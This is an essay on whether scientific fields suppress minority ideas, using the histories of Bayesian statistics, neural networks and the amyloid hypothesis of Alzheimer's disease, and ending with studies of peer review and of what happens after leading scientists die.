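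This looks more like persuasion than selection, because the old method had a well-known weakness and the new ones offered a way round it. Fisher changed his mind, and William Gosset, the Guinness brewery's statistician, apparently did too. Gosset had used inverse reasoning to derive the t-distribution in 1908, and he later gladly adopted Fisher's approach.

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge scientist, went on defending inverse probability. He argued with Fisher in print in the early 1930s, without resolving anything, and published a major book in 1939. But Jeffreys was not well placed to train statisticians, because he was a professor of astronomy. Fisher was a professor of genetics. In Statistics Views' *The key is to teach people about uncertainty*, Dennis Lindley, later the leading British Bayesian, recalls joking that the two best statisticians in the world were at Cambridge and neither worked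 in the statistics department. Jeffreys was also a terrible lecturer. Jack Good, another early Bayesian, told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that he once counted 72 "ers" in five minutes.

Some of the most impressive Bayesian work was also secret. Good and Alan Turing used Bayesian methods to break German ciphers during the Second World War. From 1962, John Tukey and colleagues used very similar methods to predict American election results for the television network NBC. According to Fienberg, whenever his colleagues asked to publish, Tukey replied that it was "too soon" and that the methods belonged to NBC's parent company. Other statisticians therefore couldn't learn from these successes, for reasons unrelated to prejudice against Bayesians.

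### The revival of the 1950s and 1960s

The revival began with people who had set out to defend the majority view. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage derived probability, understood as personal belief, from axioms about rational choice. He tried to use these axioms to justify Fisher's methods, but later decided that this was hopeless. Lindley had similarly tried to give frequentist methods an axiomatic basis in a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1953, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2014).

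Both men converted slowly. An important step for Savage was accepting the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on a set of hypotheses only through the probability each hypothesis gives those data. This is why the stopping plan doesn't affect the Bayesian calculation. Lindley recalled that when George Barnard first explained the principle, Savage was surprised that anyone so brilliant could say something so ridiculous, but Savage later wondered how anyone could deny it.

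Akerlof and Michaillat's model assumes that established scientists never switch sides, so it fits these people badly. But many of their colleagues heard the same arguments and were not persuaded. In 1962 Irwin Bross replied that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson had known these ideas in the 1920s and had moved on because the ideas were useless for scientific reporting. Decades later, John Nelder found little to disagree with in Lindley's philosophy as an account of statistical mathematics, but he thought statistical science was something else (Error Statistics, *Philosophy of Statistics*, 2012).

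It is hard to measure how far Bayesian methods had declined. Fienberg searched an index of statistical publications and found only one "Bayesian" paper from before the 1960s. But hardly anyone used the word until the late 1950s, and even Savage's book does not contain it, so the search is better evidence of when the label was in use than of when the method was. Fienberg also reports that the number of Bayesian papers and authors grew after the revival, but gives no decade-by-decade figures.

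The revival came just as American universities were setting up separate statistics departments. Savage chaired the one at Chicago, and Bayesians or people sympathetic to them helped found those at Harvard, Wisconsin, Yale and Carnegie Mellon. Fienberg thinks the revival might have failed without these departments. Most departments still remained frequentist for decades, which he attributes largely to Neyman and his colleagues at Berkeley, and to Fisher's influence on universities with strong agricultural research. When a field grows this quickly, the people who train the first wave of new staff can strongly influence what its members believe.

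### What the participants remember

Robert Kass, who was finishing his doctorate at Chicago around 1980, expected Bayesian methods to become very important within 25 years. In *A Conversation with Robert E. Kass* (Behseta, 2019), he said that only two American departments were really hospitable to them in 1981, Wisconsin and Carnegie Mellon. He looked only at those two, and Carnegie Mellon hired him. The lack of hospitable departments had narrowed his search without any department turning him down.

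Philip Dawid had a similar experience in London. As a student at Cambridge in 1966, he thought the Bayesian approach was "absolute rubbish" until a junior lecturer showed him how to use it on practical problems. He began a doctorate at Imperial College under David Cox, who wanted him to work on frequentist tests. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he says Cox "wasn't the least bit interested" in his Bayesian problems. After a year, Dawid moved to University College London to work with Lindley. He describes a mismatch of interests rather than hostility, but a student who couldn't move would probably have switched topics.

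There is some evidence of pressure in teaching. Good recalled that the statistician Maurice Bartlett did not want Cambridge to teach Jeffreys's approach alongside orthodox methods. Good thought Bartlett wanted to brainwash the students. But Bartlett may just have thought that two conflicting philosophies would confuse beginners, and the only account of his motives here comes from Good, an opponent.

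The stories about publishing are weaker evidence than they first appear. Cambridge University Press rejected Good's book on Bayesian reasoning in the late 1940s, and another publisher brought it out in 1950. Good did not know who had refereed it for Cambridge, but a colleague had seen the manuscript on Jeffreys's desk. If Jeffreys was the referee, the country's leading Bayesian may have advised against publishing the book.

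In the mid-1980s Kass submitted a paper on using simulation for Bayesian calculations, which might have put him several years ahead of the papers that made the idea famous. The journal in effect invited him to revise it, but he argued at length with the referee and never resubmitted it, although the editor tried to help. Kass is candid about this and doesn't present it as a case of prejudice, though he could have.

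These memories may be unreliable. Good believed that he had introduced the word "Bayesian" into English in 1956, but Fienberg found that Fisher had used it in 1950. Good also remembered "with great clarity" a wartime conversation with Barnard about sequential testing, including the table they stood beside, but Barnard had forgotten the conversation. Leonard (2021), in *Chapter 4 continued pragmatic seventies*, introduces a story from 1971 by warning that his brain cells may have "blown a few gaskets" since.

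Accounts of motives are even less reliable. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics reports that Lindley disliked administration and retired at 54 after discovering that new university rules allowed it. Dawid had heard, at second or third hand, that Lindley found the rule while looking for ways to get rid of the computer scientists in his department. Both accounts could be true. These interviews are good evidence of who worked where, since other records can confirm it, but much weaker evidence of why. They also come from people who had distinguished careers, so they probably leave out students who gave up Bayesian statistics because there were no jobs in it.

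### Bayesians hired Bayesians

Lindley became a professor at Aberystwyth in 1960 and at University College London in 1967. Pat Rivett said the second appointment was "as though a Jehovah's Witness had been elected Pope". Lindley did not get on with some of the existing staff, and several left. He offered one of their jobs to Dawid, who recalls, "There was no advertisement, no appointment process, no interview". Two of Lindley's colleagues from Aberystwyth also joined the department.

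Lindley fought for one professorship after another until the United Kingdom had ten Bayesian departments, according to the writer Sharon Bertsch McGrayne, whom MetaFilter's *An itinerant scholar for Bayes’ rule* quotes. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale at Carnegie Mellon. Kass remembers that one colleague converted to Bayesian methods soon after arriving and that another, who worked mainly on frequentist problems, eventually left, though Kass doesn't say why.

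Both sides showed homophily, but here it helped the minority. In the tenure model, a small minority's candidates nearly always face a judge from the other side, whereas a Bayesian who applied to Lindley faced a fellow Bayesian. A few departments like his can keep a minority approach alive while most of the field rejects it. They can also keep a bad approach alive, and Lindley's critics could reasonably have said that he was filtering too.

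Bayesians also set up their own meetings. The first of a long series took place in Valencia in 1979, and Lindley co-edited its proceedings, *Bayesian Statistics* (Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, 1980).

### The ritual in psychology

Most people who use statistics are not statisticians and have never taken part in these arguments. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that psychologists adopted significance testing as a ritual, which they perform in every study, whatever the question. They set up a "null hypothesis" of no effect, without specifying what their own theory predicts. If the p-value is below 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis and treat their theory as confirmed. By his account, more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading psychology journals used significance tests by 1955.

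Neither school behind the ritual recommended it. Neyman and Pearson wanted researchers to specify an alternative hypothesis and weigh the consequences of both kinds of error. Fisher came to reject using one fixed threshold for everything. Gigerenzer blames textbook writers, who blended the two approaches and presented the result as "statistics", without mentioning that the founders disagreed.

He also tells of a successful textbook author who included a chapter on Bayesian methods in one edition and dropped it from a later one. The author said that researchers only wanted to know how to get published, that his university promoted people for the number of papers they wrote, and that his publisher wanted a book with a single recipe. Asked what he believed, he said that deep in his heart he was a Bayesian. This is one unnamed author's excuse for his own decision, and he had a strong motive to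 blame others, but it is an example of a private view that students would never have heard about.

In 1963 the psychologist Ward Edwards, with Harold Lindman and Savage, published an accessible introduction to Bayesian methods that became widely cited, and Edwards started an annual conference that was still running in 2004. Most psychologists still carried on as before. Students who had learned one procedure, and whose future editors expected to see it, had little to gain from learning a second, so this kind of filter could work even if nobody had an opinion about Bayesian methods.

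### Which explanation fits the dates?

Many statisticians disliked subjective priors, and some of their reasons were good. In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (Lindley, 1990), even Lindley accepts that the most important objection to the Bayesian view is that probabilities are hard to assess. But Boole and Venn had attacked the priors used in inverse probability long before the method declined, and probabilities were still hard to assess when Bayesian methods spread in the 1990s. Discomfort with priors helps to explain why statisticians welcomed Fisher's alternative, but not why so many later adopted Bayesian methods.

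The amount of computing required explains the later change much better. A Bayesian analysis often has to add up probabilities over every combination of the unknown quantities. With 20 unknowns and only ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. The computing took enormous effort when Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used Bayesian methods in the early 1960s to work out who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers.

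Markov chain Monte Carlo removed much of this obstacle. The method moves randomly from one combination to another, visiting the more probable ones more often, so a record of its visits gives an approximate answer. Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith, one of Lindley's former students, published a 1990 paper on such methods that Statistics Views describes as influential. Bayesian methods then spread rapidly through many sciences. But the difficulty of computation cannot explain the original decline, because inverse probability was dominant when people did all their calculations by hand.

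In 1986 the statistician Bradley Efron asked why everyone wasn't a Bayesian, and gave ease of use as a large part of the answer. Fisher's methods were close to automatic, whereas a Bayesian had to think hard about each new problem. This explanation fits both dates, since Fisher's book made frequentist methods easy in 1925 and simulation did the same for Bayesian methods after 1990. Kass credits Efron with convincing statisticians, including Bayesians, that simulation could solve problems that were too hard for algebra.

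The reasons people gave for using Bayesian methods also suggest that usefulness mattered more than a change of philosophy. Kass says he and his collaborators use them "for the sake of convenience, not principle". In 1990 Lindley complained that many participants at one of the Valencia meetings did not seem to fully appreciate the Bayesian philosophy.

Social pressure explains both turning points poorly. It would have protected inverse probability in the 1920s, when that was the established method, and slowed the spread of Bayesian methods in the 1990s. It more plausibly explains part of the long gap between them. Physicists published the basic algorithm behind Markov chain Monte Carlo in 1953, and Bayesians took nearly forty years to adopt it. Computers were too slow for much of that time, but attention was also scarce. When a colleague told Kass in the mid-1980s that this algorithm was the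 right way to do his simulations, the comment "went right past me". If hundreds of departments had been working on Bayesian methods instead of a handful, somebody would probably have made the connection sooner, perhaps by several years, though it is hard to see how by several decades.

### Drug trials

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a drug trial. A company following FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) would usually define success in the form

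Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the true size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is how probable such an effect has to be after the trial.

For some trials, the FDA wants the company to choose c, the posterior probability of benefit required to declare success, so that the trial would wrongly declare success no more than 2.5% of the time if the drug did nothing, which is the usual frequentist standard. In a simple trial with a flat prior, setting c at 97.5% meets this standard, and the Bayesian and frequentist analyses reach essentially the same verdict.

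The stopping plan then matters again, because if the company checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the probability passes 97.5%, a useless drug will succeed about 7% of the time. To keep the overall error rate at 2.5%, the company would have to demand stronger evidence at some or all of those points. Lindley would have objected that the plan has no bearing on what the patients' results show about the drug.

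The FDA can agree to waive the 2.5% limit, especially when the prior includes evidence from earlier studies. For example, the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the agency approved in 2022, used data from a previous trial. Holding such a trial to the limit would largely cancel the benefit of the earlier data. Without the limit, a 98% probability that the drug works means a 2% probability that it doesn't, but only if the prior is sound. The company must therefore specify and justify its prior before the trial begins, and run simulations showing what would happen if the prior were badly wrong, including if the drug had no effect.

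## Did neural networks and rivals of the amyloid hypothesis meet the same resistance?

Neural networks, like Bayesian methods, returned when faster computers made them practical. A neural network is a system of many simple connected units that learns from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules it follows. Most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had abandoned the approach by about 1970, but in 2012 a neural network won a public contest by a wide margin. Critics say that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis, a theory of Alzheimer's disease, kept rival theories out of the field for decades. None of those rivals has had a comparable success, and drugs based on the amyloid hypothesis work a little.

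### The perceptron

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron to the press. It was an early neural network, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results and fired if the total passed a threshold. When it gave a wrong answer, it adjusted the weights.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the demonstration, in which a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view and got 97 out of 100 right. It responded to a figure's position and not its shape, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared on either side at random. The *New York Times* nevertheless reported that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

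The main rival to neural networks was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Some of its supporters, who included Marvin Minsky of MIT, regarded Rosenblatt as a showman, and Rosenblatt complained about the press coverage. But symbolic AI also received exaggerated publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and a researcher on the robot project featured in the article remembered the publicity as useful. Exaggerated promises therefore do not explain why only neural networks lost their funding.

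### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what these machines could not do. The simplest example of the difficulty is "exclusive or", where a unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so t is at least 0.
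- With only the first input on, it must fire, so w₁ is greater than t.
- With only the second on, it must fire, so w₂ is greater than t.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, so no amount of training will find one.

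The perceptrons in the book were more elaborate. Each had a layer of fixed detectors that looked at parts of an image, and an output unit that learned how much weight to give each detector. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black squares in an image is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at the whole image. To tell whether a figure in a 100 × 100 image is in one piece, a perceptron needs some detectors that each look at many hundreds of points. Needing such large detectors defeats the purpose of a machine that is supposed to combine many small observations.

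These theorems are correct, but they apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A network can compute exclusive or if it has an extra unit between the inputs and the output. Suppose this unit fires only when both inputs are on, and subtracts 2 from the output unit's total when it fires. If each input has a weight of 1 and the output unit's threshold is 0.5, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the output unit fires only when it should.

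Neural network researchers already knew this, but they had no good way to train the units between input and output. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" on that question, and they called testing it an important research problem.

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 that people also cannot see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even. He complained that the book treated a "temporary handhold" as the finished structure. That fairly described the book's limits, but Block could not name a training method that would have settled the dispute.

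### Who was left to reply

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that people took the book *Perceptrons* to show that neural networks could make no further progress. He argues that they read it this way because symbolic AI was becoming the established approach, with its own funding and authority.

By 1969 few people were left to object. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved into signal processing for antennas and telephones. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network in 1966 and switched to symbolic robotics. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but he could not get money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid for most symbolic AI. His supporters at the Office of Naval Research could offer grants of around $40,000 or $50,000,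 compared with hundreds of thousands or even millions from ARPA. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

The decline was well under way by 1966, so Minsky and Papert's book cannot have started it, although many of its arguments were circulating before it came out. Minsky and Papert did want to affect funding. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that part of their drive came from seeing money go to neural networks. He also complained that AI researchers had wrongly used the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. Neural networks were popular again by then, so he had a reason to play down his part.

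Olazaran's interviews are valuable, but his conclusion partly follows from his method. He belongs to a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so cannot cause it. Yet Rosenblatt's side had a serious technical problem that could reasonably have led a funder to go elsewhere. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. This was a good reason to spend less on perceptrons, but not to conclude that nobody would ever train a network with several layers.

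A minority of researchers kept working on neural networks, mostly in Europe and Japan or in psychology and neuroscience, where symbolic AI had less influence. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on them at MIT until 1975, recalled "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate in Edinburgh in 1972 and has worked on neural networks ever since. He says in an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024) that for a long time the networks "didn't work very well".

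### Back-propagation and a second decline

The missing training method was back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slightly different weight gives a slightly different error. The program then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error E would change if each weight w changed a little. It adjusts every weight to reduce the error:

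new w = old w − (step size) × ∂E/∂w

Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone in AI was looking for such a method. The delay in adopting it was probably the clearest harm caused by the earlier neglect of neural networks. The mathematics was old and the computers of the 1970s could run small networks, so a larger field might have adopted the method about ten years sooner.

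The revival did not last. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* blames a 1988 critique by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who attacked neural networks as an explanation of how people learn language. Hinton gives a simpler explanation in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, where he says that in the 1990s other methods were easier for a novice to use and "did as well or better" on many problems. If so, much of the second decline came from ordinary competition, and researchers who dropped neural networks were responding sensibly to the results they had.

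In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) tried to measure these changes. They collected 106,278 publications that mentioned neural networks or related terms and 65,522 that mentioned terms from symbolic AI, and compared how many publications each group cited over time. Symbolic AI dominated from the early 1960s, but neural networks regained a clear lead in the mid-1990s. This is surprising because Hinton remembers that interest had died by then.

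Both may be right. The search terms for symbolic AI included "expert system" and "Lisp", a programming language, both of which were going out of fashion. The terms for neural networks would have picked up any paper by an engineer who used one to control a factory. Neither list included support vector machines, a statistical method popular with machine learning researchers at the time. The study therefore compares neural networks only with symbolic AI, although by the 1990s neural networks were losing to other methods.

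### The ImageNet contest

In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Li had worked on it for more than two years although colleagues discouraged her, and she recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that "people did not believe in data". An annual contest used 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. Each program trained on these images and then made five guesses at the label for each new photograph.

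In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Every entrant had the same training images and the organisers kept the test labels to themselves, so a judge's opinion of neural networks could not affect the score. Few scientific tests are this clear-cut, and the result quickly ended the old majority's dominance in image recognition.

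*La revanche des neurones*, the French version of the study by Cardon and colleagues, quotes a researcher's account of the conference session where Krizhevsky presented the result. Leading experts objected that the method would fail on other tasks. Li asked Yann LeCun, another long-time neural network researcher, whether the network was fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun said it was exactly the same. The researcher remembered the scores only approximately, as 17% and 27%, so the dialogue may be approximate too. The experts' doubts did not last long, because neural networks also went on to win in speech recognition and translation.

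### Were the computers just too slow?

Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, thought so. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, he says there were "no impressive results until computers grew up".

A rough calculation supports him. The 2012 network needed about 4 billion arithmetic operations each time it learned from an image. It went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, or more than 400 million billion operations in total. One of the fastest computers of 1969, the CDC 7600, could do about 10 million a second, so the training would have taken well over a thousand years, whatever grants Rosenblatt received. Special-purpose hardware would have been faster, but a commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that it would have used an unaffordable amount of silicon.

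However, useful networks could be much smaller. By 1989 LeCun's group at Bell Labs had one that read handwritten digits, and banks later used such networks to read cheques. The lack of data was also partly the field's own doing, since Li met resistance to building ImageNet from people who thought algorithms mattered more. (She could not have built it in 1980, though, because she needed the internet to collect the photographs.)

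Inadequate hardware explains why neural networks did not prevail in 1975 or 1985, but the shortage of researchers better explains why back-propagation took so long to catch on. Even with generous funding throughout, neural networks would probably have prevailed only a few years earlier.

### The case for amyloid

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had died with dementia in her fifties. He found plaques between the neurons and tangled fibres inside them. The plaques consist mainly of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of this fragment starts the disease, and the tangles and the death of neurons follow.

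For decades, doctors regarded Alzheimer's as a rare disease of middle age. APM Reports (2019) describes how, in the 1970s, a handful of neurologists and leaders of the new US National Institute on Aging argued that mental decline in old age was the same disease. That argument helped them raise money from Congress, and it also meant that a discovery about younger patients would seem to apply to older patients too.

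Those discoveries came from genetics. Starting in 1987, researchers found that mutations in three genes raise amyloid levels and cause Alzheimer's before age 65. People with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of one of these genes, usually have plaques by age 40. In 2012 researchers reported a rare variant of the same gene that lowers amyloid production and protects against the disease.

This is much better evidence than plaques in patients' brains. Plaques might be a by-product of dying neurons, but people have their genes from birth, so in these families the change in amyloid must come first. It was reasonable for funders to back amyloid heavily, and Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, accepts that there were good reasons for the enthusiasm. But Yassine asks whether researchers generalised too quickly from these families to the far more common form that begins in old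 age. The inherited form and other early cases make up only about 5% of all cases.

### Refused grants and rejected papers

For a 2019 investigation in the medical news outlet STAT, the science writer Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists whose ideas fell outside the amyloid hypothesis. They told her that its supporters had influenced which papers the top journals published and who got grants, tenure and speaking invitations. Begley wrote that the most influential researchers "systematically thwarted alternative approaches".

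Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester thinks that the virus behind cold sores may help cause Alzheimer's. Several journals rejected her 1991 paper reporting the virus in patients' brains before a less prominent one accepted it. In 2004 she applied for a fellowship meant for unconventional research. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but another called the subject "a fringe topic", and she did not get the fellowship. In 2010 a reviewer of another application held it against her that she had few papers in leading journals. If journals had rejected her papers because of her theory, this reviewer was penalising her for the theory a second time, perhaps without being biased against it.

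Rachael Neve had helped discover the first amyloid gene, so she was unlikely to have been prejudiced against the hypothesis. She said an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told her to work with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants, and she later left the field. Nikolaos Robakis said one of his junior researchers moved to a safer subject after watching Robakis's proposals fail.

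These accounts agree with each other, but Begley had sought out people with a grievance. NIH turns down most applications on any subject, and an applicant cannot easily judge whether a rejection was unfair. Robakis himself received NIH money continuously. Later articles that repeat Begley's charge add no independent evidence.

The reviewers also had some scientific grounds. Itzhaki's 1991 study found the virus in the brains of elderly people without Alzheimer's as well as in those with it. That year a pathologist reported that many people who die without dementia have amyloid plaques, which raised the same problem for the amyloid hypothesis. The amyloid hypothesis could survive this finding because it had genetic evidence, while the virus hypothesis had nothing comparable. But early funding is supposed to help researchers gather the evidence that a new hypothesis lacks.

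Two prominent amyloid researchers gave Begley different answers. Paul Aisen rejected the idea that more openness would have sped up progress. Dennis Selkoe denied any deliberate attempt to block rivals and blamed small budgets, but had "no doubt" that broader research would have left the field more advanced. Selkoe's answer is more telling because he had little to gain from it. Budgets were small at first, and NIH spending on Alzheimer's rose from $425 million in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2019. A small budget makes long shots harder to fund, but it does not require nearly all the money to go to one idea. Raymond Tesi, who runs a company with a rival treatment, estimated that about 90% of Alzheimer's research spending in 2015 went to work based on amyloid.

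Drug companies had their own reasons to favour amyloid drugs. One industry scientist told Begley that an executive's career could survive the failure of an amyloid drug, because leading academics had recommended it, but might not survive the failure of anything else.

Research fraud is a separate problem, because faked images can deceive reviewers even in a field with no bias. A biased field may be slower to notice, since people check welcome results less carefully. Piller's *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure* describes a case of apparent misconduct that a whistleblower brought to him in December 2021. A prominent 2006 paper on one form of amyloid contained manipulated images, and in 2024 most of its authors agreed to retract it for that reason. The genetic evidence does not depend on the retracted paper.

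### What the drugs achieved

For years, every drug that targeted amyloid failed. Supporters of the hypothesis replied that the drugs had removed too little amyloid or that patients had started them too late. Critics saw these as excuses. Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer’s Causes and Treatments* recounts how Biogen stopped two trials of its drug aducanumab in March 2019, then announced months later that a new analysis had shown a benefit at high doses in one of them. A rival idea would probably not have had so many chances.

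But the supporters were partly right. Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear plaques much more thoroughly than most earlier drugs, and each slowed the disease in a large randomised trial of people with early symptoms. Both trials used a scale of dementia severity that runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores for worse symptoms:

| | Lecanemab (published 2023) | Donanemab (published 2023) |
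| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length of trial | 18 months | about 17.5 months |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Reduction in decline | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling or fluid on scans, drug against placebo | 12.6% against 1.7% | 24.0% against 2.1% |

If patients decline at a steady rate, those on either drug had declined by the end about as much as those on placebo had five months earlier. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but a few patients died of swelling or bleeding.

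The neuroscientist Adrian Owen, cited in 康 (2026), *抗阿茲海默症藥物療效定義引論戰 醫療界籲以病患為中心*, points out that researchers have never agreed on how large an Alzheimer's drug's effect must be to matter to patients. They can therefore call the same result "modest" or "meaningful" without contradicting each other's figures.

In April 2026 the Cochrane organisation, which reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. It found "trivial" effects on thinking and dementia severity at 18 months, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*. But the two trials in the table account for only about a sixth of those participants. Most of the rest were in trials of other antibodies, including several that cleared little amyloid. The review is good evidence that this class of drugs has been disappointing, but weaker evidence about the two best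 ones.

Evidence on longer treatment is mixed. *Morbus Alzheimer* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that lecanemab's effect may last for five years, but everyone in the main trial could take the drug after the first 18 months, so there was no longer a placebo group for comparison. In *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer’s Drugs Are a Bust*, Simons (November 2026) described a study that casts doubt on whether removing amyloid makes much difference in the long run. Simons writes for a website that campaigns against many psychiatric drugs, so the headline deserves some caution.

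Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis now hope earlier treatment will work, because amyloid starts to build up 15 to 25 years before symptoms appear. In 2025 a study reported on people with inherited mutations who had started an antibody before they had symptoms. Among the 22 who took it longest, for about eight years on average, it seemed to halve the risk of developing symptoms. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny and the comparison was not randomised.

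### What happened to the rivals

The rival ideas have since had some proper tests and have mostly done badly. Bryostatin, which is meant to restore connections between neurons, missed its main goal in a trial only months after Begley's article appeared. The article also mentioned a trial of an antiviral drug based on the same theory as Itzhaki's work, and results in 2025 showed that the drug did not slow the disease. Tesi's anti-inflammatory drug missed its main goal in a trial the same year. In November 2025 semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that some researchers hoped would reduce inflammation in the brain, failed in two trials with about 3,800 people.

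These failures make it less likely that the amyloid camp was holding back a cure. They don't rule it out, because the patients in these trials already had symptoms and the drugs may have come too late, an explanation amyloid researchers can also give for their own failed trials. After thirty years of generous funding, amyloid researchers could also choose their best drug, dose and patients for a trial, whereas most of their rivals were on their first or second attempt.

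Companies are now pursuing a wider range of Alzheimer's treatments. The headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Alzheimer's disease* include promising but uncertain results from Biogen for a drug against tau, the protein in the tangles, and Sanofi's purchase of a company with an experimental drug that acts on the brain's immune cells. Another company hopes to use a cholesterol drug, and Roche is seeking a fast route to approval for a new amyloid antibody. The headlines do not show how the money is divided, so it is unclear how far amyloid's share has fallen from Tesi's 90%.

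### How the cases compare

In both fields, the majority had good arguments but drew stronger conclusions than those arguments supported. Minsky and Papert's theorems did not cover networks with several layers, and the amyloid mutations did not show what causes most dementia in old age. People who doubted the majority found it harder to get funding, and some moved to other subjects.

The biggest difference is that an outsider could prove the majority wrong more easily in neural networks than in Alzheimer's research. Three people in Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with two graphics cards and had their score within months. A large Alzheimer's trial takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a dissenter needs the support of a drug company, which will probably ask leading academics for advice. Each trial also tests only one theory. The trial in which lecanemab slowed the disease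 by 27% was evidence that amyloid plays some part, but it did not show whether a drug aimed at something else would have done better.

We can therefore estimate, at least roughly, how much the neglect of neural networks set back research, but nobody can do this for Alzheimer's. Daniel Alkon, whose company developed bryostatin, told Begley that without amyloid's dominance the field would be 10 or 15 years ahead, but his own drug's failure is a reason to doubt that figure.

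As with Galileo, people tell the story of neural networks' exclusion only because the networks eventually succeeded. Anyone who judged the danger of filtering from this case alone would overestimate how often excluded ideas are good.

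## What do studies of peer review, grants and careers show?

Studies of thousands of papers, grant applications or careers do not depend on which excluded ideas people remember, but they have difficulty separating the reasons for rejection. Colleagues may reject work because it contradicts what they believe, because it is unfamiliar, or because it is bad. Rejecting bad work is part of a reviewer's job, and a dislike of unfamiliar work would hurt novel extensions of the accepted theory as well as challenges to it. Most studies measure novelty or citations, which are much easier to count than disagreement.

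### When a leading scientist dies

If eminent scientists keep other people's ideas out of their fields, newcomers should enter when those scientists die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 leading researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They took recent papers from each researcher's laboratory and used text-matching software to find other papers on the same topics, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, matched on journal, year of publication, citations and the scientist's age.

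After a death, papers by the dead scientist's co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield of 100 papers this would mean about 2 fewer from co-authors and 8 more from other people. Most of the extra papers were highly cited ones:

| Papers by non-collaborators, ranked by later citations | Change after the death |
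| --- | --- |
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

(The changes in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance.) The growth came largely from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

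Hardly any of the stars had the power over grants or journals to keep outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure deterred outsiders, so nobody had to block them. Consistent with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with an above-average citation record, compared with about 4% after the death of a less cited star.

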